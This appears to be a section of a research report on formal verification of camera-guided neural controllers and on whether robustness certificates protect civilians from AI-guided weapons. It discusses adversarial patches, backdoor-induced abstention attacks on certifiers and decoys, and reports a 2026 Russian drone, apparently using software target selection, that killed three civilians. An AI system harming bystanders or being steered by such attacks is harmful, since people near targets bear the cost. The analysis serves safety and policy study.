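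Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied this idea to the taxiing problem in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They measured the network's errors on runway pictures from a flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of those errors. They worked backwards from the edges of the runway, 10 metres either side of the centre line, to find every state from which some sequence of errors within the limits could take the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. An aircraft that started on the centre line was safe for limits that covered up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent the same controller was no longer safe, although others with different settings were.

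The analysis is strong, but it starts from measured error limits. These limits exclude 0.32 percent of the observed errors, and errors outside the test set could be larger. If each image independently had a 0.32 percent chance of exceeding the limits, all 300 images in a run would stay within them only about 38 percent of the time. If an error briefly exceeds the limits, the aircraft may still stay on the runway, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

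Lin and colleagues also show why ordinary simulation is a poor substitute for such an analysis. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state of a simulated rover that steers around obstacles. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the reachability analysis found, because random errors rarely occur in the most harmful order. A verification tool can also mark safe states as unsafe. In a simplified version of the problem, an established tool marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a volume of states as unsafe. It enclosed the possible states in boxes, and the excess grew with each step, much as interval bounds loosen from layer to layer.

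The analysis can also start with the vehicle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion while allowing the network's estimates to take any value. This lets researchers ask what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe before they try to prove that it does.

### How a poor search makes the limit too small

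The reliability of a measured limit depends on how well the search finds large errors. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), Theau, of Airbus, and Ducoffe, of Airbus and the research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry, tested this on a system that estimates an aircraft's position during a runway approach. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in the picture, and a geometric program calculates the position from them. The researchers rotated 100 pictures and changed their contrast, as might happen when an aircraft banks or the light changes, and looked for the combinations that caused the largest position errors.

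They compared three ways of searching for the largest error. The standard attack method calculates the direction in which the error grows fastest and moves that way. The simplest alternative tries random combinations of rotation and contrast. GeoRobust, an existing program they adapted, divides the whole range of rotations and contrasts into rectangles and keeps subdividing those that might still contain the largest error.

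The standard method did no better than random search when only the rotation could change, and worse when the contrast could change too. Within rotations of 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error it found levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres, the study's threshold for failure, within two seconds per picture. The standard method probably falls short because the error rises and falls irregularly as the picture turns, and a method that only moves towards larger errors stops at the nearest small peak. Theau and Ducoffe conclude that the standard method gives "overly optimistic" estimates of robustness. A reachability proof that relied on such an estimate could be mathematically correct and still leave out views that occur in ordinary flight.

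The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The standard method has to calculate slopes through the position program, which required a substitute version of that program. The substitute produced more extreme errors than the original on real detections, so it may account for part of the gap. The threshold is also very generous, since the median error on unaltered pictures was already about 200 metres. Whenever the network failed to find the runway, the study counted an error of 5,000 metres. Such a failure is easier to notice than a wrong position, and a system that abstained in these cases might be much safer than these figures suggest.

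GeoRobust searches for the largest error but does not prove that it has found it. In theory, it converges on that error only as the number of trials grows without limit, and only if the error changes smoothly enough. Theau and Ducoffe at one point overstate their results by describing rotations at which GeoRobust found no failure as a zone of guaranteed robustness. They also examined only single images and left sequences of frames for later work.

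### Verifying a model of the camera with the controller

Instead of limiting the network's error, researchers can try to include the pictures themselves in the analysis. If *R*ₜ is the set of states that the system could be in at step *t*, the next set is

*R*ₜ₊₁ = every *f*(*s*, *u*(*o*)) with *s* in *R*ₜ and *o* in *I*(*s*)

Here *s* is a state, *o* is a picture, *u*(*o*) is the steering that the network and controller compute from the picture, and *f* is the vehicle's motion. The difficult part is *I*(*s*), the set of all pictures the camera could take in state *s*. Engineers have good formulas for how an aircraft rolls along the ground, but none for all the pictures its camera might take.

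For simple scenes, geometry may be enough to model the camera image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses perspective geometry to calculate the network's input from the aircraft's position during a runway approach. This turns the closed-loop problem into several problems that an ordinary network verifier can solve. The method works only if the runway's shape determines the image, because the formula leaves out clouds, skid marks and parked vehicles.

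In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to draw the pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that stand for everything else that varies, such as which painted dashes are visible. They fed its output into a small taxiing network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of a picture, so a verifier can examine it over complete ranges of those numbers.

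They divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle in each, for any picture the generator could produce. From these they worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting distance if its heading is reasonably straight, and that it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

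The proof holds for the pictures that the generator can draw, and a real picture will almost never match one of these exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. This is a sensible test of the generator, but it doesn't extend the proof to real pictures. They also reduced the range of the two extra numbers after noticing that the generator drew faulty pictures near the ends of the range. That was reasonable, but it means they set the boundary of the guarantee by inspecting the generated pictures rather than by using limits from the physical world.

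The task was also easier than it sounds, so "TaxiNet has been verified" would be a misleading summary. The training pictures came from a simulated 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers shrank colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which reduces 216,000 numbers to 128. Leaving the runway means straying 10 metres from the centre line, whereas Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

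*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the earlier generator's unexplained numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Its camera model was more accurate than the earlier generator on taxiing pictures not used in training, even in a version with about a fifth as many adjustable values. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler model that produces exactly one picture for each state. This makes verification easier but leaves out all variation between pictures taken from the same place.

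Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a simulated car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Previous work, using an earlier generator that drew grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. The new method decided all 10,000, proving that the car stops in time from 6,536 and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so it has to be done before a system enters service.

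For colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues used their own camera model and decided just over 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours. To make this feasible, they replaced the network that estimates the distance with a simpler kind. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres on new pictures, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. The main gap, which they acknowledge, is that they trained and tested the camera model on simulated pictures, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

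### Random starting points and worst-case pictures

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the work by verifying only a random sample of starting states. For each one, a verifier checks every picture that the generator could draw during the run. If *V* of *N* starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − *δ*

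share of safe starts ≥ *V*/*N* − √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*N*))

The study used 2,000 starting states. At 95 percent confidence, the formula's square-root term is about 0.03, so even if all 2,000 passed, the formula would guarantee safety for only 97 percent of starts. The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because chance enters only through the starting state, while the images may be the worst the generator can produce. Since each trial is a complete run, there is no need to multiply probabilities across images.

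The theorem also requires every real picture, in every state and environment, to lie within a distance ε of one that the generator can produce. The paper reports no measured value of ε for its experiments, and measurements on sample pictures could not establish that the bound holds for every real picture. The experiments again used grey pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. They covered taxiing (which the paper's summary calls landing), simulated driving and a model car in a miniature city, for which the team labelled 400 pictures by hand.

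*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the network's errors as random too. It models TaxiNet as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The model can give a realistic failure rate for ordinary operation. But if a misleading marking on the ground causes the same error repeatedly, the probability of the next error depends on more than the aircraft's position and heading, and the calculated rate can be far too low.

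### CertVLA and certificates over complete runs

The methods described so far need a description of what the camera might see. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the pictures that arrive during the run. It protects robots that run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. It adapts the masking idea behind PatchCleanser, but accepts movements that are close enough to each other, because movements are continuous quantities and two of them will hardly ever agree exactly.

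At each decision, the computer hides one region of the picture and calculates a movement. It then also hides a second region, trying every position, and checks that the movement never changes by more than a set tolerance. One of these positions must cover the patch completely, wherever it is, so a movement that passes every check is close to one the network would have produced with the patch hidden. The robot carries out that movement. If a check fails, the computer starts again with a different first region. If no first region passes, the robot uses the best movement found, but the whole run loses its certificate because every decision must pass.

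This holds whatever the patch looks like, and the patch may move between decisions. It depends on several conditions:

- The patch must fit inside a square of a stated size in every picture. A pattern that is 38 pixels wide from 2 metres away is 76 pixels wide from 1 metre, so a robot that approaches a patch can leave the guarantee without any change to the patch.
- Each movement is close to an undisturbed one for the position that the robot has reached. Small permitted differences can still add up, and the theorem does not limit how far they carry the robot from its undisturbed path.
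- The certificate guarantees success at the task only if every run made up of such movements succeeds. Lu and colleagues state this as an explicit extra condition, and they do not prove it for real tasks.
- The tolerance comes from runs without an attack. In the main experiments the team set it so that up to half of such runs could fail to earn a certificate. Fewer would fail with a looser tolerance, but each certificate would then say less.

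In CertVLA's simulated handling tasks with patch attacks, between 62 and 94 percent of runs both succeeded and earned a certificate, depending on the robot's model. These figures depend on the particular attacks the team tried, whereas PatchCleanser's certified accuracy counts pictures on which no permitted patch can succeed. Each CertVLA certificate is valid against any permitted patch, but a different patch might prevent more runs from earning one. Nobody can know before a run starts whether it will be certified.

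A real robot arm did less well. It succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with one, and six with a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. Ten trials are too few to show that the defence helped, since the difference between four and six successes could easily be chance. The trials do show that the check can run on a physical robot, which has been shown for few of the other guarantees.

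### When an opponent arranges the scene

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for an airport, where nobody is trying to mislead the camera. The table shows how an adversary would affect them.

| Approach | What it assumes about the pictures | Why an opponent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error limit with reachability analysis | Errors stay within limits observed on test pictures | The test pictures do not contain the opponent's changes |
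| Geometric camera model | Position and the known shape of the scene determine the picture | The opponent can add or cover markings |
| Learned camera model | Real pictures match ones that the model can draw | The model has learned only from ordinary scenes |
| Random sample of starting states | The camera model is accurate, and future starts resemble the sample | The opponent may be able to choose an unfavourable start |
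| CertVLA | All changes fit into one small square | The opponent can make larger changes or several separate ones |

The analyses also assume that the layout of the scene is fixed, with a runway or obstacle that does not move, and that the description of the vehicle's own motion is correct. An opponent who only changes what the camera sees does not affect that description, but wind or damage might.

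Reachability analysis handles an opponent well because it already considers the worst sequence of errors, but it lacks a proved limit on the error in scenes the opponent has arranged. To prove such a limit, engineers would need single-image guarantees that cover every view within the set of reachable states, without gaps. Current results are far from this. Even without an opponent, Durand and colleagues could certify only a small share of runway images for small camera movements. Whole-run guarantees seem more likely to come first for slow vehicles in controlled places, where people can inspect the scene beforehand and the vehicle can stop when a check fails.

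None of these studies provides a certificate for a fielded weapon. They concern taxiing and landing aircraft, cars, a rover and robot arms, mostly in simulation. Such a certificate could still exist, because the studies did not look for one and a manufacturer or an armed force could hold one without publishing it. A credible certificate would have to specify the images it covers and the outcomes it rules out. The outcomes are simple to specify for a taxiing aircraft, because the position of the runway's edge is known in advance.

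## What the guarantee should protect: the mission or the people near the target

Everyone wants to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway, but a weapon can fail in two ways that matter to different people. It may miss its target, which is a loss to the army that launched it, or it may hit someone else. A claim that camera guidance is "resilient" could be about either failure.

### Four meanings of resilience

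The word can refer to at least four properties:

- The output does not change. The software gives the same answer for every picture in the perturbation set.
- The output is correct. The answer matches what is really in front of the camera.
- The weapon reaches the chosen target. If *T* is the target and *H* is everything and everyone the weapon hits, *T* belongs to *H*.
- The weapon attacks nothing else. If *I* is everything and everyone the operator means to attack, all of *H* belongs to *I*.

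*H* includes people hit by blast or fragments, although an army might record them separately.

None of the first three properties implies the fourth. A classifier's output is stable if it labels a school bus "truck" under every permitted change, but a weapon that attacks trucks will then attack the bus. The software may correctly label a truck that is delivering bread, and the weapon will attack it. A drone may hit exactly the truck its operator chose and also kill people at a bus stop beside it. The fourth property does not make a weapon militarily useful, since a drone that never takes off satisfies it.

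Hit rates have the same limitation. If a drone reaches its target in 90 percent of flights, the other 10 percent might end in empty fields or might all end at the nearest similar vehicle, and the hit rate would be the same. A strike that reaches its target but also kills bystanders still counts as a hit. The rates of 70 to 80 percent quoted for Ukrainian drones therefore don't show how often those drones harmed someone they were not meant to.

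### From a certificate to safer civilians

Written out in full, the argument that robustness certificates protect civilians has four premises:

1. No opponent can change the software's answer.
2. If no opponent can change the answer, it is correct.
3. If the answer is correct, the object is a lawful target that the operator means to attack.
4. If the weapon has chosen the right object, it hits that object and nothing else.

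A sound certificate establishes only that the vision system's answer stays the same under changes in the perturbation set. Any other claim, including that the weapon will not hit civilians even when someone tries to deceive it, needs separate evidence.

A stable answer may be wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every picture. Every picture then receives a certificate, but the certificates are useless. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers on test images, where the correct labels are known, but during a flight there is no correct label to check against.

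Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. This seems too strong, because a certificate for the altered picture still rules out errors caused by changes within the certified limit, though the software may have made an error on its own.

A certificate can guarantee a wrong answer if the changes it covers are large enough to alter what people see in the picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network for handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87 percent. The certificates covered changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this limit, they altered digits to try to make people read them as different digits. The network tended to keep its old answer, as the certificates required. It agreed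 with people on 60 percent of the pictures altered by a program and on only 12 percent of those altered by hand.

Changes of 0.4 are very large, and certificates of this kind for colour photographs cover only a few brightness levels, far too few to turn a truck into a bus. The result is therefore mainly a warning about larger perturbation sets, but a version of the problem already exists for patch certificates. If a distant truck fits inside the square that a patch may fill, a certificate that no content in that square can change the answer also covers a picture of a bus in the same place. The software would then provably give the same answer if a bus replaced the truck.

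The detector may also correctly identify something that nobody may lawfully attack. The label "truck" covers army trucks and bakery trucks, and a certificate is equally valid for both. Outlook India notes that civilians may enter the area, or a person's status may change, between the launch and the strike. A soldier who surrenders may look much the same as before to a detector built to find people. A guarantee that covers changes to the picture, however large, doesn't address these problems, because they can occur when the picture hasn't changed at all.

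### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Even if the software chooses the target its operators wanted, the weapon may miss. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front line, in a group of about six. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, but according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* adds that the drone struck the wall of an apartment building, near people sheltering there.

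The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the drone's final target, most likely propane tanks at the station. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small commercial computers inside drones of this type. Ukrainian officials say the data on one computer was unencrypted, and that specialists could read terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

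Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. Antena 3's account of the investigation, *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, acknowledges that a drone without an antenna might simply follow a programmed route, but adds that such a drone would not need this kind of computer. The computer is weaker evidence of target selection than this suggests, because scene matching also requires one, and the terrain images suggest that the drones used theirs for that. The code is the best evidence that the software also selected targets, but the public descriptions of it come from the Ukrainian side.

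The link to the drone that killed the three people is less direct. Reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, which Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says came from earlier attacks. Investigators also examined wreckage of the fatal drone, but Meduza notes that this wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. Outlook India points out that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

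There is some support from before the strike. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov had already described a drone of the same type that carried only a camera and a computer. He said that autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed, and that caution seems right. Russia was probably testing category selection on these drones, and it is reasonable to infer that this drone was using it on 6 July. The claim that it was heading for the propane tanks is less certain, because it never reached them.

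How much the software decided is also debatable. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon, calls the strike a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting, because people selected the station and software picked the aim point. Hindustan Times describes the station as an area where the operators had designated no target. If the target was a particular tank rather than the station, the software chose it, and the drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system.

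Either way, the same properties failed:

| Property | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The output does not change | No known failure. Nobody has reported an attempt to deceive the camera. |
| The output is correct | Unknown. The software may have recognised the tanks, something else or nothing. |
| The weapon reaches the chosen target | Failed, whether the target was the station or a tank. |
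| The weapon attacks nothing else | Failed. The explosion killed three people beside another building, unless the operators meant to attack them too. |

A certificate against deception would probably have made no difference, since there was apparently no deception. If the camera system did not recognise the building as an obstacle, the fault lay in perception, but a certificate for recognising propane tanks does not cover recognising obstacles. If it did recognise the building, the fault lay in the steering. A proof for the whole flight could in principle cover both faults, but it would have to include the buildings around the target.

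The public evidence may never show which it was. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate that some drones failed to explode and that one computer was readable.

A hit might not have been better for the people nearby. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that Russia's tests had targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations as well as military recruitment centres. Exploding tanks at a working petrol station might have killed more people than the explosion at the wall. The fourth property depends on what the operator means to attack, so a weapon can have all four properties and still kill civilians if the operator aims at them.

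The number of flights matters too. Beskrestnov has since said that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of such drones every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. If 30 flew each day and one in ten hit something other than its target, about 90 would do so in a month.

### Breaking off when unsure

Abstention, meaning that the weapon breaks off its attack when its evidence is too weak, can reduce these hits. The rule for continuing might require a certificate for the current picture or a minimum confidence score.

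Suppose that, in 100 flights without this rule, 70 hit only the target, 20 miss harmlessly and 10 hit something else. The rule breaks off 25 of these flights: 15 that would have hit only the target, 2 that would have missed harmlessly and 8 that would have hit something else. If breaking off is itself harmless, 55 flights still hit only the target and 2 hit something else. The army has lost 15 successful attacks and prevented 8 wrong hits, or just under two lost attacks for each wrong hit prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many lost attacks the army would accept to prevent one wrong hit, which can't be determined mathematically. In this example, the rule is worthwhile if the army would accept at least two.

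An opponent can exploit the rule by using something in the scene to raise doubt on every flight, so that the weapon never attacks. This spares bystanders but defeats the weapon without making the software give a wrong answer.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrated attacks that make classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs abstain. The share of answers with a certificate fell by up to 95 percentage points. The attacker had tampered with the training, so the experiments do not show how easily someone could cause abstention by arranging a scene. But some checks, such as PatchCleanser's, are fragile even without such tampering.

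What happens next depends on the fallback, the procedure that takes over when the system abstains. Lorenz and colleagues calculate overall performance as

overall performance = (1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *v*

where *a* is the share of cases in which the system abstains, *u* is the performance of the main model and *v* that of the fallback. If *u* is 0.7 and *v* is 0.3, an opponent who raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces overall performance from 0.66 to 0.34. For a weapon, "performance" would normally mean hits on the target. The formula then leaves out whom the weapon hits when the fallback fails.

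A drone in its last seconds of flight, with its link jammed, must either continue on weaker evidence or stop. It can't ask a person to take over, as a self-driving car can, and it has no time to run a slower, more precise check. Lorenz and colleagues describe this as a choice between integrity, meaning the system does its task properly under attack, and availability, meaning it keeps working at all. Continuing preserves the chance of a hit but gives up the protection that abstention was supposed to provide.

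Stopping is not always safe either. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so if it breaks off an attack over a city, it still has to come down somewhere with its explosives. Abstention therefore protects bystanders only if the weapon has a safe way to end its flight and enough time to change course. Even then, a commander who keeps losing attacks to simple tricks has a strong reason to lower the threshold or turn the rule off.

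### Decoys

The usual certificate also does not protect against decoys, because it only guarantees that the software gives the same answer for a picture and slightly altered versions of it. When a camera films a dummy tank, the picture is unaltered and accurately shows an object built to look like a tank. The software may classify every picture in the perturbation set as a tank, and the certificate is then valid even though the answer is wrong. A more realistic dummy may even produce a larger certified radius.

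Enlarging the perturbation set doesn't solve this. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, producing an image at a distance of 19 from the original. Random noise at the same distance left the goldfinch in place, so any limit on distance either allows both changes or excludes both. A better measure of distance would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would already solve the recognition problem the certificate was meant to help with.

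No network *f* can tell a real tank from a dummy when both produce exactly the same picture *x*. Its output *f*(*x*) is the same for both, so any definite classification is wrong for one of them. Abstaining avoids the error, but the weapon must then also abstain when the tank is real. The only other remedy is evidence that differs between the two objects, such as heat, movement or information from another source. A certificate for a system with several sensors could use this evidence, but it would have to state an assumption about what the decoy's builder cannot imitate. That depends on the opponent's skill and budget, and no one can prove it from pictures.

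A decoy in an empty field may save lives by drawing the weapon away from people, but one beside houses endangers the residents. The same reasoning applies to civilian objects that nobody built to deceive, such as a tractor that looks like a military vehicle from above. Protecting the tractor's driver requires the same additional evidence, even when there is no opponent.

### When resistance to deception protects civilians

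Supporters of certificates could reply that a weapon that is easy to deceive is also easy to divert onto civilians. Someone trying to protect a tank might put up a pattern that makes a detector report a tank at a nearby bus stop, perhaps without meaning to endanger anyone there. If the detector is proven to resist every pattern of that kind, the diversion fails, and the people at the bus stop are safer than they would be with an uncertified weapon.

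This reply is sound only if the proof covers false detections and wrong classes. DetectorGuard would not help, because it covers only attempts to hide an object. The object that the weapon would head for without the deception must also be one that it can hit without killing the people around it, and the steering must work. The opponent must also be limited to changes that the proof covers, and it does not cover good decoys.

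The benefit also depends on what people do with the certificate. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who trust a guarantee may see no need for other security measures. An army might remove the person who confirms each target, or use the weapon in towns where it previously would not have. If the share of flights that hit the wrong thing falls from 10 to 5 percent but the number of flights rises from 100 to 300, wrong hits increase from 10 to 15.

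Antena 3 reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI. They argue that a weapon with a camera can make a decision before it hits, while unguided bombs and artillery shells fall without "seeing" what they will hit. This is plausible if the alternative is shelling the same street. But a camera protects people only if the software recognises them and aborts the attack or turns the weapon away in time. The accounts of the code from Zaporizhzhia describe the targets it was meant to find but no rule for sparing people nearby.

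The reply fails when the target itself is civilian. If staff at the petrol station had hidden the propane tanks from the drone's camera to protect themselves and their customers, a guarantee against that deception would have protected the attack.

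## How armed forces decide that the evidence is enough

Armed forces test a weapon, judge the remaining risk and leave the decision to a responsible official. They do not usually wait for proof that the weapon will work. The United States and Britain have published rules for this process, and neither set of rules includes a general requirement to prove mathematically that a camera-guided weapon is robust before using it.

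### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons that select their own targets and also to weapons that home in on a target an operator has selected. Engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software, which means checking that the weapon meets its specification and that it does what its users need. They must also test it in realistic conditions. Together with training and doctrine, this work has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

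- works as expected against opponents who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator before continuing;
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but sets none itself, and says only that the standard should match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. "Verification" here does not mean formal proof. A certificate could count as evidence, but the directive does not require one.

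The directive's definition of failure is much broader than the perturbation sets that certificates cover. It includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Unintended engagements include attacks on the wrong object and unacceptable harm to bystanders. The directive therefore covers what matters most to people near the target, which is that the weapon attacks nothing else.

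Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than eliminating them. The directive expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. It leaves officials to choose between lost attacks and wrong hits, the same choice that arises when a weapon can break off its attack.

If a weapon selects its own targets, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". The main exemptions are for operator-supervised defensive weapons that attack objects, such as incoming missiles.

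Last-mile autonomy is also exempt from the senior review, because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous, but the testing requirements still apply. Some missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This safeguard governs what is in view rather than how the software behaves, and an opponent can weaken it by placing a decoy near the target.

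It is not always clear which weapons need the review. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group a person selected, and therefore whether three senior officials should have examined the evidence beforehand.

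An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A robustness certificate is stricter, since it lapses with any retraining. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

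Outsiders can rarely see how much evidence armed forces have accepted as enough in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. It may have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

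The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition covers more than any certificate does, but it is much less exact, because the memorandum does not state what level of performance a system must maintain or in which circumstances.

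More precise standards could follow. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. These methods may be partly classified.

Congress may also write the testing rules into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved a draft in June that would do so and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version was less specific, and Liang considered the Senate draft's prospects uncertain.

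In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, without announcing the change. The new text suggests that it expects weapons to become more autonomous. According to Bloomberg, which obtained the doctrine and whose report NDTV republished, it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

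The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. An official attributed this position to Directive 3000.09 in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The position may match current practice but not the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without further human involvement.

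Removing the operator raises the standard that the software must meet. Suppose the software picks the wrong object in one attack out of 50, and an operator who confirms every target catches nine out of ten of these errors. One attack in 500 then goes wrong. Without the operator, the software's own error rate would have to fall to one in 500 to match this, and the army would need more evidence to show that it had.

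### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software unrelated to weapons, unlike US Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons whether or not it uses AI. JSP 936 requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and it calls for more scrutiny where the risk is higher.

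British military engineers have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A robustness certificate can support one step of such an argument, for instance that faint noise does not change the detector's output. The rest of the argument shows what else needs evidence, such as the response to decoys or the path of a drone that breaks off its attack. A safety case makes it harder to present a proof about one part as a proof about the whole weapon, though it does not make the evidence any stronger.

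### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose that a weapon hits the wrong thing with probability *p* on each flight and that the flights are independent. The probability of seeing no such failure in *n* test flights is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If this probability is below 5 percent, a clean series of tests would be a surprising result. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which it equals exactly 5 percent:

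*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were above this limit, at least 95 percent of such test series would include a failure.

| Test flights without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To support a claim that a weapon hits the wrong thing no more than once in 10,000 flights, an army needs about 30,000 flights without any such hit. If one of those flights failed, the army could claim only a rate of at most about 1.6 in 10,000, and it would need roughly 47,000 flights with only that one failure to support the original claim. In the example with the operator, 150 clean trials are enough to show that the software errs at most once in 50 attacks, but showing a rate of at most one in 500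 takes 1,500 clean trials.

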